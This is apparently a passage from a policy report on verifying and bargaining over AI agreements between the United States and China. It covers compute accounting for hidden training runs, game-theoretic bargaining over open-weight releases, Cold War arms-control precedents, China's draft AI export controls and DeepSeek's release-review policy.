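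An agreement might also restrict research, for example on more efficient training methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Research can take far less computing power than a large training run, so chip records alone would probably miss some of it.

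### Showing that nothing stronger exists

To support a claim that a country has no such model, inspectors would first have to find the country's AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips from the factory and rely less on searching for secret data centres, because a government can disguise a building and a lab can spread one training run over several sites. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost at once if both governments let them in. Chips sold in earlier years would be harder to trace, and smuggled chips even harder.

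Current proposals leave gaps even if inspectors find every large data centre. Baker and colleagues aim to detect work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware controls, excludes consumer graphics chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers how to prove that a declared cluster ran no undeclared jobs, but not how to find hidden clusters. A lab could also improve an existing model with more post-training, which can take much less computing than a full training run.

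Employees may notice activity that monitoring instruments miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to the first Gemini, and a state hiding a comparable project would need all its contributors to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something.

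One proposed check relies on staff who don't know that anything is wrong. The lab loads the training code it has declared onto a laptop, and an engineer reads the parts related to their own work. Representatives of both governments are in the room but can't see the screen. The inspectors take away only a hash of the code, which shows whether it matches the code the lab declared elsewhere. An engineer who notices that the code is wrong can tell the inspectors at the next private meeting.

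A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat checks based on personnel. Labs also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering, which leaves fewer potential witnesses. Harack and colleagues consider these checks quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

Intelligence agencies could look for a hidden model's effects. Scher and Thiergart expect a powerful model in wide use to show up in economic data, but they say that using one for AI development or cyber operations may leave few visible signs. Both uses are among those that worry a rival most.

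### Accounting for a year of computing

Inspectors can also compare what a lab's chips could have done with what the lab says they did. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, averaged over a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds:

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If the lab published one model that year and trained it with 10²⁵ FLOP, that training accounts for 0.8% of the total. The whole fleet could have done it in just under three days. The remaining compute could have trained more than a hundred models with the same amount of compute each.

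This does not mean that the lab has a hidden model. Serving users takes computing power every day, and researchers run many experiments, some of which fail. Suppose the lab's users send and receive ten trillion tokens a day, and that the published model has 104 billion active parameters, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. At two operations per active parameter for each token, serving them takes 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If the lab also declares 3.8 × 10²⁶ for research, its accounts look like this:

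| Use over the year | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training the published model | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.8% |
| Serving users | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 60% |
| Experiments, failed runs and post-training | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 30% |
| Unexplained | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9% |

The unexplained computing could have trained eleven models on the scale of the published one, or it could be a measurement error. If the chips were on average 10% slower than the inspectors assumed, it would disappear, and if they were 10% faster, it would double. Such errors are likely, because Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's capacity in use varies from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job. Accounts of this kind can rule out a large hidden run much more easily than a small one. They would have to be accurate to within 8% to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and to within 0.8% for a run of 10²⁵.

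Even an honest lab's figures may not match inspectors' measurements, because chips often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results in memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a lab that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is slightly more than the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Published weights make some of these entries easier to check, because outsiders can measure what the model costs to run. A lab could not easily exaggerate that cost. Outsiders would still have to rely on the lab's own records for the number of tokens served. If most customers used an unpublished model, outsiders would also have to trust the lab's figure for its cost per token, or test the model in the secured facility.

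Inspectors would also like to tell training from serving without reading any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. That result came from a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate disguise. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily tolerate a 20% slowdown in training to make it look like serving.

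They see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but it could not exchange data fast enough to take part in an ordinary large training run. If the lab in the example limited its serving chips this way, inspectors could set aside 60% of the fleet's work without seeing any user's data. The limits would hinder work with video and images, and newer methods of training across distant machines might get around them.

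Even perfectly balanced accounts would not prove that the lab has no stronger model, because the research entry might include a secret one under an ordinary name. To find out, inspectors would have to look at what the experiments produced, which few labs would welcome.

### How soon the methods could be ready

The methods that governments could use soonest tend to require the most access:

| Method | Readiness | Main risk to secrets |
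|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | Immediate, if admitted (Scher and Thiergart) | Location and layout of data centres |
| Inspectors read code | Little new technology needed (Scher and Thiergart) | Training methods and possibly weights |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | Staff may disclose more than agreed |
| Hashes matched on secured chips | 1–4 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Flaws in the chips could expose weights |
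| Repeating parts of a training run | 1–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Code, data and checkpoints enter a shared facility |
| Network devices | Months to build, longer to install widely (Harack and colleagues) | Devices could contain spying functions |
| Meters inside AI chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread (Ansari) | Flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture |

These estimates are for technologies that mostly do not exist yet in the form a treaty would need. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. In April 2026, Ansari still found that the hardware methods treaties need most are the least mature.

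For now, two governments could probably check a narrow claim about a declared model if they let inspectors in. They could also gather some evidence about undeclared models from chip counts and interviews, but they could not confirm that a rival has no stronger model. A negotiator who needs something verifiable soon would do better to ask for a supervised test of a named model or a limit on very large training runs at known sites.

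## Does a concession made before the talks earn anything in them?

A government that wants a supervised test of a rival's unreleased model has to offer something in return. Whether it can offer models whose weights its labs have already published depends on what the rival would lose by refusing.

### The bargaining problem in numbers

Suppose O and C, the open-weight and closed-weight states of the earlier example, can each put a value on access to the other's models. C gains 10 from access to O's models, and O loses 4 by giving it, perhaps because C can search the models for weaknesses. O gains 8 from access to C's models, and C loses 5 by giving it. If they trade, O is better off by 4 and C by 5.

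If O publishes before the talks, C has its 10 whatever their outcome. In bargaining theory, a side's *disagreement point* is what it has if the talks fail, and neither side will accept a deal that leaves it with less. Publication raises C's disagreement point from 0 to 10 and lowers O's from 0 to −4. Granting access would now leave C 5 worse off and bring it nothing new.

| Outcome | O | C |
|---|---|---|
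| No access either way | 0 | 0 |
| O and C trade access | 4 | 5 |
| O publishes first and C gives nothing | −4 | 10 |
| O publishes first, then pays C 6 for access | −2 | 11 |

A deal is still possible after publication, because C's access is worth more to O than C loses by granting it. But O has to give something else in return, such as a tariff cut, worth between 5 and 8. With a tariff cut worth 6, O does better than if it had got nothing for its weights, but much worse than if it had traded them.

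O can still bargain with the models it hasn't released. Suppose its labs plan two more, each worth 3 to C. C would give up something it values at 5 to keep the releases coming, but only if it believed O would otherwise stop. If C thinks there is a 50% chance of a stop, O's promise to continue is worth only 3 to it, and C refuses. C has to be more than 83% sure of a stop before the promise is worth 5.

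The order of delivery matters too. If C waits for one of the two releases before granting access, only the other is left to gain, and C won't give up 5 for something worth 3. If C grants access at the start, O has what it wanted and may stop publishing. They could avoid both problems by splitting C's access into two parts, perhaps two separate tests, each a loss of 2.5 to C, and exchanging one part for each release.

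Whether C believes O's threat to stop publishing depends on how much O benefits from publishing. Suppose each release harms O's security by 1 unit but brings it 2 units of benefit from foreign users and free improvements. O would then hurt itself by stopping, so C can expect it to keep publishing if the talks fail. C can therefore ignore the threat unless O commits itself beforehand, for example with a law that forbids releases until C grants access.

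If publishing helps O more than it harms O, it is not a concession. Chinese labs give reasons for publishing such as the need to win customers abroad, which suggests that much of their publishing is not a concession. A government may see harms that its labs ignore, so a release that is profitable for Moonshot could still be a loss for China. But Beijing would have to persuade the Americans of that loss before it could ask for compensation.

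### Can giving first build trust?

In the example, both sides know exactly what everything is worth. Real governments are unsure what their rival intends, and they might learn something about its intentions from a concession it made without getting anything in return.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood built a strategy on this idea in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whatever the response, and invites the other side to match it. The next step can be larger if the rival reciprocates, but the initiator stops if the rival takes advantage. No step should leave the initiator unable to defend itself. Osgood called this strategy graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

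A friendly step is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile state would be less willing to take it. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) builds a theory of reassurance on this idea, in which trustworthy states can identify each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model with simple numbers. In each of two rounds, two states choose whether to cooperate or hold back. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a partner who cooperates. A hostile state prefers exploitation, so it gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits its partner. Either type gets 0 if both hold back and −1 if it cooperates and the other does not. The first round counts for less than the second.

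Suppose that each state sees only a 20% chance that the other is benign, that the first round counts half as much as the second, and that each would take early cooperation as proof of good intentions. A benign state that cooperates at once has a 20% chance of getting 1 now and 2 later, and an 80% chance of losing 0.5. On average it gets 0.2. The other results follow in the same way:

| Type of state | Cooperates in the first round | Holds back in the first round |
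|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hostile | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Only the benign state cooperates, so the gesture reveals its intentions. If the first round mattered only a tenth as much as the second, a hostile state would cooperate too, to set up a bigger betrayal later. Even a benign state would not take the risk if the two rounds mattered equally. With 20% trust, the gesture works only when the first round matters between 40% and 67% as much as the second.

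When Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory, medium stakes worked best, as the theory predicts. But benign players cooperated less often than they should have, and low initial trust made reassurance much harder. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Costly signals mostly changed the minds of people who needed the least reassurance, so they drove opinions further apart.

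By this standard, publishing weights is a weak signal of good intentions. A hostile government would also let its labs publish if the releases attracted users and gave away nothing it needed for itself. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training is somewhat more informative, because a hostile state would want a model that can hack. But such a state could weaken the published model and keep a stronger one, so American officials can't infer much from the removal.

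### What a state risks by revealing its abilities

Publication reveals what a country can build, and states sometimes want rivals to know that. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet device that would destroy the world deters no one because the Americans haven't heard of it. A secret military capability can be more useful in a war than a known one, but it has no political effect until someone learns of it.

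Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* (winter 2019–20) that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when the rival may be unable to counter it. Presumably a state loses less by exposing something it could replace. A published model that several labs could match fits the first condition quite well. The second is more doubtful, because a rival with the weights can study the model for weaknesses and use it to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does.

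In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the further risk that the technology will spread. With open weights, this spread is certain because everyone else can download them too.

The United States has revealed AI abilities while giving away less than an open-weight release would. Chinese officials could learn from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview what the model could do, but little that would help them defend against it. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can lead a rival to spend money on defences against something it only half understands. A state that keeps its model weights closed can therefore impress its rival without granting access, and has less reason to make concessions in an agreement for the chance to do so.

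Openness can also expose a state to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but the same information may help the other side win a war. An agreement works only if monitoring can do the first without endangering the state under inspection.

A calculation based on their model shows how this can fail. Suppose that a secret weapons effort costs a state 1, has a 10% chance of success in a given period, and would bring a gain of 60. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The state loses a reward of 10 if its cheating comes to light, either because monitors detect the effort or because it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons. If *p* is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded, and we ignore the discount for later payoffs,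 monitoring deters cheating when

(0.1 + 0.9*p*) × 10 ≥ 5

so *p* has to be at least 44%. If the weapons would bring a gain of 80, it has to be at least 67%. Now suppose that monitoring with a detection rate above 60% would reveal so much about the state's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the agreement. The two sides can then agree to ban the less valuable weapons but not the more valuable ones.

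Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The problem is worst when the inspected item is small, resembles something civilian and sits close to other secrets. Unreleased AI models have all these features, so even a lab that is hiding nothing has good security reasons to refuse inspectors.

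Their model also predicts that a state without an agreement will stay closed, because openness would give its rival an advantage without getting anything in return. China's open-weight AI releases don't fit that prediction. Either the weights reveal little that could hurt China, or Beijing has not treated the releases as security decisions. Both explanations would make it harder for China to demand much in return for them.

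### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

On 10 June 1985, three months after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan to propose that both countries stop testing nuclear weapons. On 28 July, without waiting for agreement, he told Reagan that Soviet tests would stop from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States also refrained. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses letters, diaries and internal memoranda to trace what followed. Gorbachev renewed the halt several times and kept to it until an American test in February 1987. In those 19 months the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

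Reagan offered instead to let a Soviet team observe and measure a test in Nevada. His administration had several reasons not to stop testing. It was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union's own modernisation had slowed. Some officials thought the Soviets had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before the halt, and Reagan told reporters that they had "finished their tests". The moratorium included no means of verification, and American officials remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abandoned it three years later. Gorbachev also announced the halt publicly the day after writing to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda.

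The bargaining example explains most of this. While the Soviet Union refrained from testing, the United States got the benefit without giving anything in return. Gorbachev's threat to resume was credible, since he eventually carried it out, but Reagan valued his own tests more than a continued Soviet halt. Each renewal also gave the Americans more reason to think the halt would continue whatever they did.

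The argument that the moratorium built trust rests on later events. American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss nuclear testing. The two countries visited each other's test sites in January 1988 and ran a joint verification experiment that year, and two older treaties limiting tests came into force in 1990. The scholar Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that Soviet persistence despite American refusal began to reduce Western distrust. The moratorium probably helped, but Gorbachev was also making much larger concessions, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan, so its effect is hard to isolate.

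An American official can say that Chinese labs give away the weights of models they are about to replace, just as Reagan said the Soviets were giving up tests they no longer needed. The main difference is that Gorbachev could end his testing moratorium at any time, while a lab can withhold its next model but can't take back one it has published. The moratorium also restrained Soviet weapons development, whereas a lab keeps the full use of a model it publishes.

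### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced on television on 27 September 1991 that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use in battle, from surface ships and attack submarines, take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not make the American ones conditional on its response.

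Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, warheads for tactical missiles and all nuclear mines, to take 503 long-range missiles off alert, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. Bush announced further cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, announced his own the next day.

Each side had its own reasons to cut, although this looks like Osgood's strategy at its most successful. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons and wanted them in secure storage. He also faced a large budget deficit, and the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships. A Soviet Central Committee official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Some of Gorbachev's advisers doubted that the American offer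 was genuine, and the savings may have helped persuade them.

Bidgood and Revill also point to good relations between the two leaders and to both countries having largely finished modernising their arsenals. Bush had an American diplomat brief Gorbachev, then telephoned him before going on television. All of these conditions were missing or weaker in 1985, so nobody can say which one made the difference. The cuts never became a binding treaty, and Moscow did not adopt everything Bush had suggested.

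Bush had given up weapons he was content to lose, and Gorbachev did the same, so the Soviet response was not a concession made in exchange for Bush's cuts. A Chinese open-weight release could similarly lead an American company to publish a model's weights, because the company also wanted developers to adopt its products. The company would be matching the Chinese release, but this would not help Beijing see a model that the company had good reason to keep secret.

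Bush's offer also reduced a danger to the Soviet Union, because stored or dismantled weapons threatened it less. Publishing a model leaves the publisher's arsenal intact and may create a new danger for both countries if someone misuses the model, so it is less suitable as a reassuring gesture.

This time, Gorbachev's one-year test halt helped to prompt a bill in Congress for an American pause. The bill became law in October 1992, seven years after his first halt and after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The United States has kept to its moratorium since then.

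### The American warhead count of 2010

The closest parallel in arms control to publishing weights may be disclosure. On 3 May 2010, during a conference in New York on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States revealed the size of its nuclear stockpile. The Defense Department's fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, gave a total of 5,113 warheads in September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The total did not include several thousand retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

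Britain followed on 26 May, when Foreign Secretary William Hague told Parliament that the country's stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads. France had already stated in 2008 that it had fewer than 300. Russia and China did not respond with their own totals.

The United States still benefited from the disclosure, which shows that a state can have good reasons to disclose something even if its rivals give nothing back. Countries without nuclear weapons were at the conference to ask whether the nuclear powers were disarming, as the treaty requires, and a fall of 84% was good evidence that the United States was. These countries were the main audience for the figure, much as developers and customers are the main audience for a lab's weights.

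Russia was willing to tell Americans about its warheads. Under the New START treaty, which the two presidents had signed less than four weeks earlier, each country had to report its deployed strategic warheads to the other and admit inspectors. Russia accepted because it got American figures and could inspect American sites in return. The unilateral disclosure covered the whole American stockpile, and Russia had no need to match it because the total was already public.

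The Trump administration declined to release a new total in 2019, and the Biden administration resumed the disclosures in 2021. Neither decision led Moscow or Beijing to publish their own figures. A threat to stop disclosing can only work on a rival that would miss the information, and neither government seems to have valued a yearly update enough to make a concession for it. A state that releases open-weight models would have more leverage than Washington had if its rival used the models rather than only studying them.

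Published weights are easier to verify than a warhead count. Foreign governments had to take the US figure of 5,113 warheads largely on trust, while anyone can run a published model and measure what it does. Publishing weights also gives a rival a working model, whereas a warhead count doesn't help anyone build a warhead. A state that publishes weights therefore gives away more than one that discloses a number, but this doesn't create any stronger obligation to respond.

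### Credit for opening services markets

Trade negotiators have tried to solve this problem with a rule. The *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995) of the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers industries such as banking and telecommunications. Article XIX commits WTO members to further rounds of negotiation, and its third paragraph requires them to decide in each round how to treat *autonomous liberalisation*, the market opening that countries have done on their own since the previous round.

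Without such a rule, a government that wants to open its telephone market has a reason to wait until it can get something in return. Some WTO members made this argument during the talks, and others added that the provision was meant mainly for developing countries. The negotiating guidelines of March 2001 went further than the treaty. They required members to give credit for such measures under criteria agreed by all members, according to *Autonomous Liberalisation of Trade in Services*, a European Communities paper submitted to the talks.

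Members took two years to agree on those criteria. The WTO's *Press Pack Briefing Notes* (2003) date the agreement to 6 March 2003, about eight months after countries had begun sending each other requests and less than four weeks before their first offers were due. The agreed terms, or *modalities*, included no formula for weighing an old reform against a new concession. A country that wanted credit had to seek it from its trading partners in ordinary bargaining.

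By 20 June 2003, 27 WTO members, counting the European Union as one, had submitted initial offers with 642 improvements to their commitments. The WTO's summary does not break these down by motive, so it is impossible to tell how many were credit for past reforms. The WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2022) explains that the services talks had by then become part of the wider Doha round. Members never completed that round, so any credit in the offers did not become part of a final agreement.

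The rule therefore established that early concessions deserve some credit, but not how much or from whom. Even so, WTO members had accepted the principle in a treaty before they made the reforms in question. China and the United States have no such agreement covering AI models, so Beijing would be asking for credit that Washington never agreed to give.

In the talks, a country that has already opened its market can still offer to *bind* the reform, which means promising the other members that it will last. This gives foreign companies a guarantee they didn't have before, because the country could usually have closed the market again under its own law. A member that later wants to withdraw a bound commitment has to negotiate compensation.

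Published weights need no guarantee, because nobody can recall them. The nearest equivalent would be a promise about future models, for example that O's labs will keep publishing all models below an agreed level of danger for five years. In the bargaining example, if C saw a 50% chance that publishing would stop, it would value such a promise at 3. It would not grant full access in return, but it might agree to a single supervised test that left it worse off by 2.

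O's government could bargain with this promise only if it controlled its labs well enough to keep it. C would also have to want the releases. If C thought that published models helped criminals more than they helped its own companies, it would instead make concessions in return for a promise to withhold the dangerous ones.

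## Can a government stop its labs from publishing?

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government can stop only future releases. China's ability to promise more releases, or threaten to stop them, therefore depends on how much control its officials have over models that its labs haven't yet released.

### From private meetings to a draft

Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, led the talks, and the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. Reuters broke the story on 7 July. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, officials were considering export restrictions or licences for both closed-weight and open-weight models. They might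 also treat the theft or leak of a lab's model technology as an offence under the National Security Law of 2015. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks also covered overseas access to unreleased models. Restricting that access could have given Beijing a say in any supervised test by Americans, because the testers might have needed a licence as well as the lab's consent.

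The talks did not delay Moonshot, which launched K3 nine days after the Reuters report and published the weights before the government had announced any rule. The Trivium China Podcast described Beijing as trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models, the security risks and its own ability to control them. Opinions differed on the size of the risks. RANE rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, while CAISI's tests had put its hacking ability closer to Opus 4.6's.

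The only written proposal that Gradient Flow knew of in July came from a roundtable of legal scholars and had no official status. It would have sorted models into tiers, from light registration for basic tools up to a top tier of future models that would stay inside China. This domestic-only tier would have ended foreign white-box access to the best Chinese models. It would also have hurt China considerably, since openness partly makes up for the country's shortage of chips. Cheung and Wang quote Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that the government sets the stage and the market operates. A domestic-only tier would have required much more government intervention than that.

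The draft that followed in October was milder than some of the ideas from July. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* mentions a proposal to bar TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The October draft instead offers easier licences to Chinese companies that have their chips made abroad. The labs evidently had some influence over the rules. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said officials had changed some of the AI items after the first version and addressed many of the companies' concerns, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

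### What Announcement No. 48 would restrict

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48 of 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export technologies listed as *prohibited* and need a licence to export those listed as *restricted*. They can freely export technologies that aren't in the catalogue, but have to register the contract.

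Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that 14 of the 40 technologies would be prohibited and 26 restricted. In AI, the prohibited group would include:

- large models trained on China's "core data", a term that Chinese law uses for data bearing on matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy;
- AI agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work;
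- AI technology for generating malicious code and altering it to avoid detection.

The restricted group is broader. It would cover the most powerful models, models of any size trained on the less sensitive category of "important data", and AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. It would also cover some chip designs and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

The bans depend on a technology's data or purpose. No model would be prohibited just for being very capable, so the scholars' domestic-only tier was not kept in that form. The item on malicious code could still affect general-purpose models, since one that writes good software can often write an exploit too. The ministry's phrase seems to describe dedicated tools, but officials could read it more broadly. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported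 that, in the same week, anyone could download the weights of Z.ai's newest model.

For the most powerful models, the draft requires a licence if a model meets any one of three tests. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), citing the annex to the announcement, lists them as training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

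Suppose a Chinese lab now wanted to publish a new model with the same design as Kimi K3:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | Roughly 0.9–2.8 × 10²⁵, on the assumptions used earlier | Probably below |
| 2 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion | Above |
| Global top ten | First on a frontend coding leaderboard in July 2026 | Depends on the evaluation and the date |

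The parameter test settles the matter, assuming that officials count all the parameters and not just the active ones. The compute test would miss the model by a wide margin. With 104 billion active parameters, it would have to train on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 160 trillion, which is three and a half times what DeepSeek reported for V4.1-Flash. A model that used two trillion parameters for every token would reach the same threshold after only about 8 trillion tokens. Mixtures of experts can therefore grow very large without coming near the compute limit, and most of the big Chinese models are mixtures of experts.

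Officials can check the parameter count from the model file, whereas they would need the lab's records to check the training compute. But size is a poor measure of ability. A lab could stay under the limit with a model of 1.9 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash suggests that a much smaller model can match an older large one. The ranking test would catch a small model that performed very well, but a lab can't be sure of the result in advance. Public leaderboards disagree, and a model could drop from ninth to eleventh within days because two American companies had released new models.

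### Why publishing gets an easy licence

The controls would not apply to Kimi K3 itself, because the draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that the exemption covers past releases. A new release of a restricted model would need a licence, but the ministry intends to grant it automatically, so that the company can release the model almost as soon as it files.

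The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it leaves China:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| New publication of weights | Automatic licence |
| Hosted use through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Light version that runs on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
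| Other local installation abroad | Licence required |

According to Xie and Huang, the ministry's criterion is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A foreign customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, so no technology has moved. Publishing weights is the most complete transfer possible by that criterion, yet it gets one of the easiest licences. A lab could face a full review for installing a restricted model in one foreign bank's data centre, but could publish the same weights to the whole world, including that bank, with an automatic licence.

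The ministry says the exception supports open-source innovation, which fits the policy Xi announced in July. The exception makes less sense as a security measure, because an American agency would keep almost all its access to Chinese models under the draft. The agency could still download new releases and use hosted models as a customer.

The ministry also promises extra support for exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A licensing system can favour some countries only while the technology stays closed, because members and non-members have the same access once a lab publishes the weights.

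### The duty to register

One part of the announcement took effect on publication. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list, even if the export had already begun. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice.

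Publishing weights under an open licence permits people abroad to use them, so it appears to fall under the second case. The registration form was clearly written for ordinary technology sales. It has fields for the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected value of the export, but a published model has no particular recipient or destination, and its price is zero.

The rule on foreign control has a recent precedent. In April 2026, the state planning agency demanded the reversal of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus, Caixin reported.

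On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuantantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. DeepSeek did not immediately answer requests for comment, so the account's post is the only source for its registration.

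The companies registered something they had already been doing for years, so the headlines that called this an approval overstated it. Token Runner points out that a registration is not a licence, and ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, after the duty took effect. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size limit. Moonshot was not one of the two companies that the account named in October, but it could have registered later, and the announcement doesn't require companies to make their registration public.

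Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. When Token Runner checked MOFCOM's pages on 28 October, it found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue. The announcement gives no date for the final version, and the registration duty has no end date of its own.

### DeepSeek's own test

DeepSeek has meanwhile given itself the power to refuse a release. Its policy of 3 December 2026, with its separate approvals for hosting and publishing, assigns a model to one of three levels in each of the policy's four risk areas:

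| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest published model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest published model, but below the leading hosted ones | Further risk analysis, mitigation and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | Documented safety margin and committee approval |

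DeepSeek will test every model without its server-side filters before publishing it. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (Zhao, 2026) lists three questions that DeepSeek's evaluators must answer in order: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release can reduce the risk enough. The third question is much harder to answer for published weights, because users can remove most safeguards. The same weights might therefore pass as a hosted service but fail as a download.

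Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek's own committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it may invite outside experts. No seat is reserved for a government official. Liu doubts that labs will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit, and DeepSeek has kept considerable discretion. It relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that it has not committed to publishing the full safety analysis of its strongest models. It does promise to accompany each release with a statement of the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing, which would give foreign evaluators some background that the weights alone don't provide.

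DeepSeek's levels and the government's tests could easily give different results. A mediocre model with 2.1 trillion parameters would need an export licence, although DeepSeek might put it at L1 in every area. A small model that was outstanding at persuading people but ordinary at everything else could fall outside the government's tests, yet DeepSeek would put it at L3 for manipulation. A single L3 result triggers the strictest conditions, because the published weights would include the dangerous ability unless the lab changed the model first.

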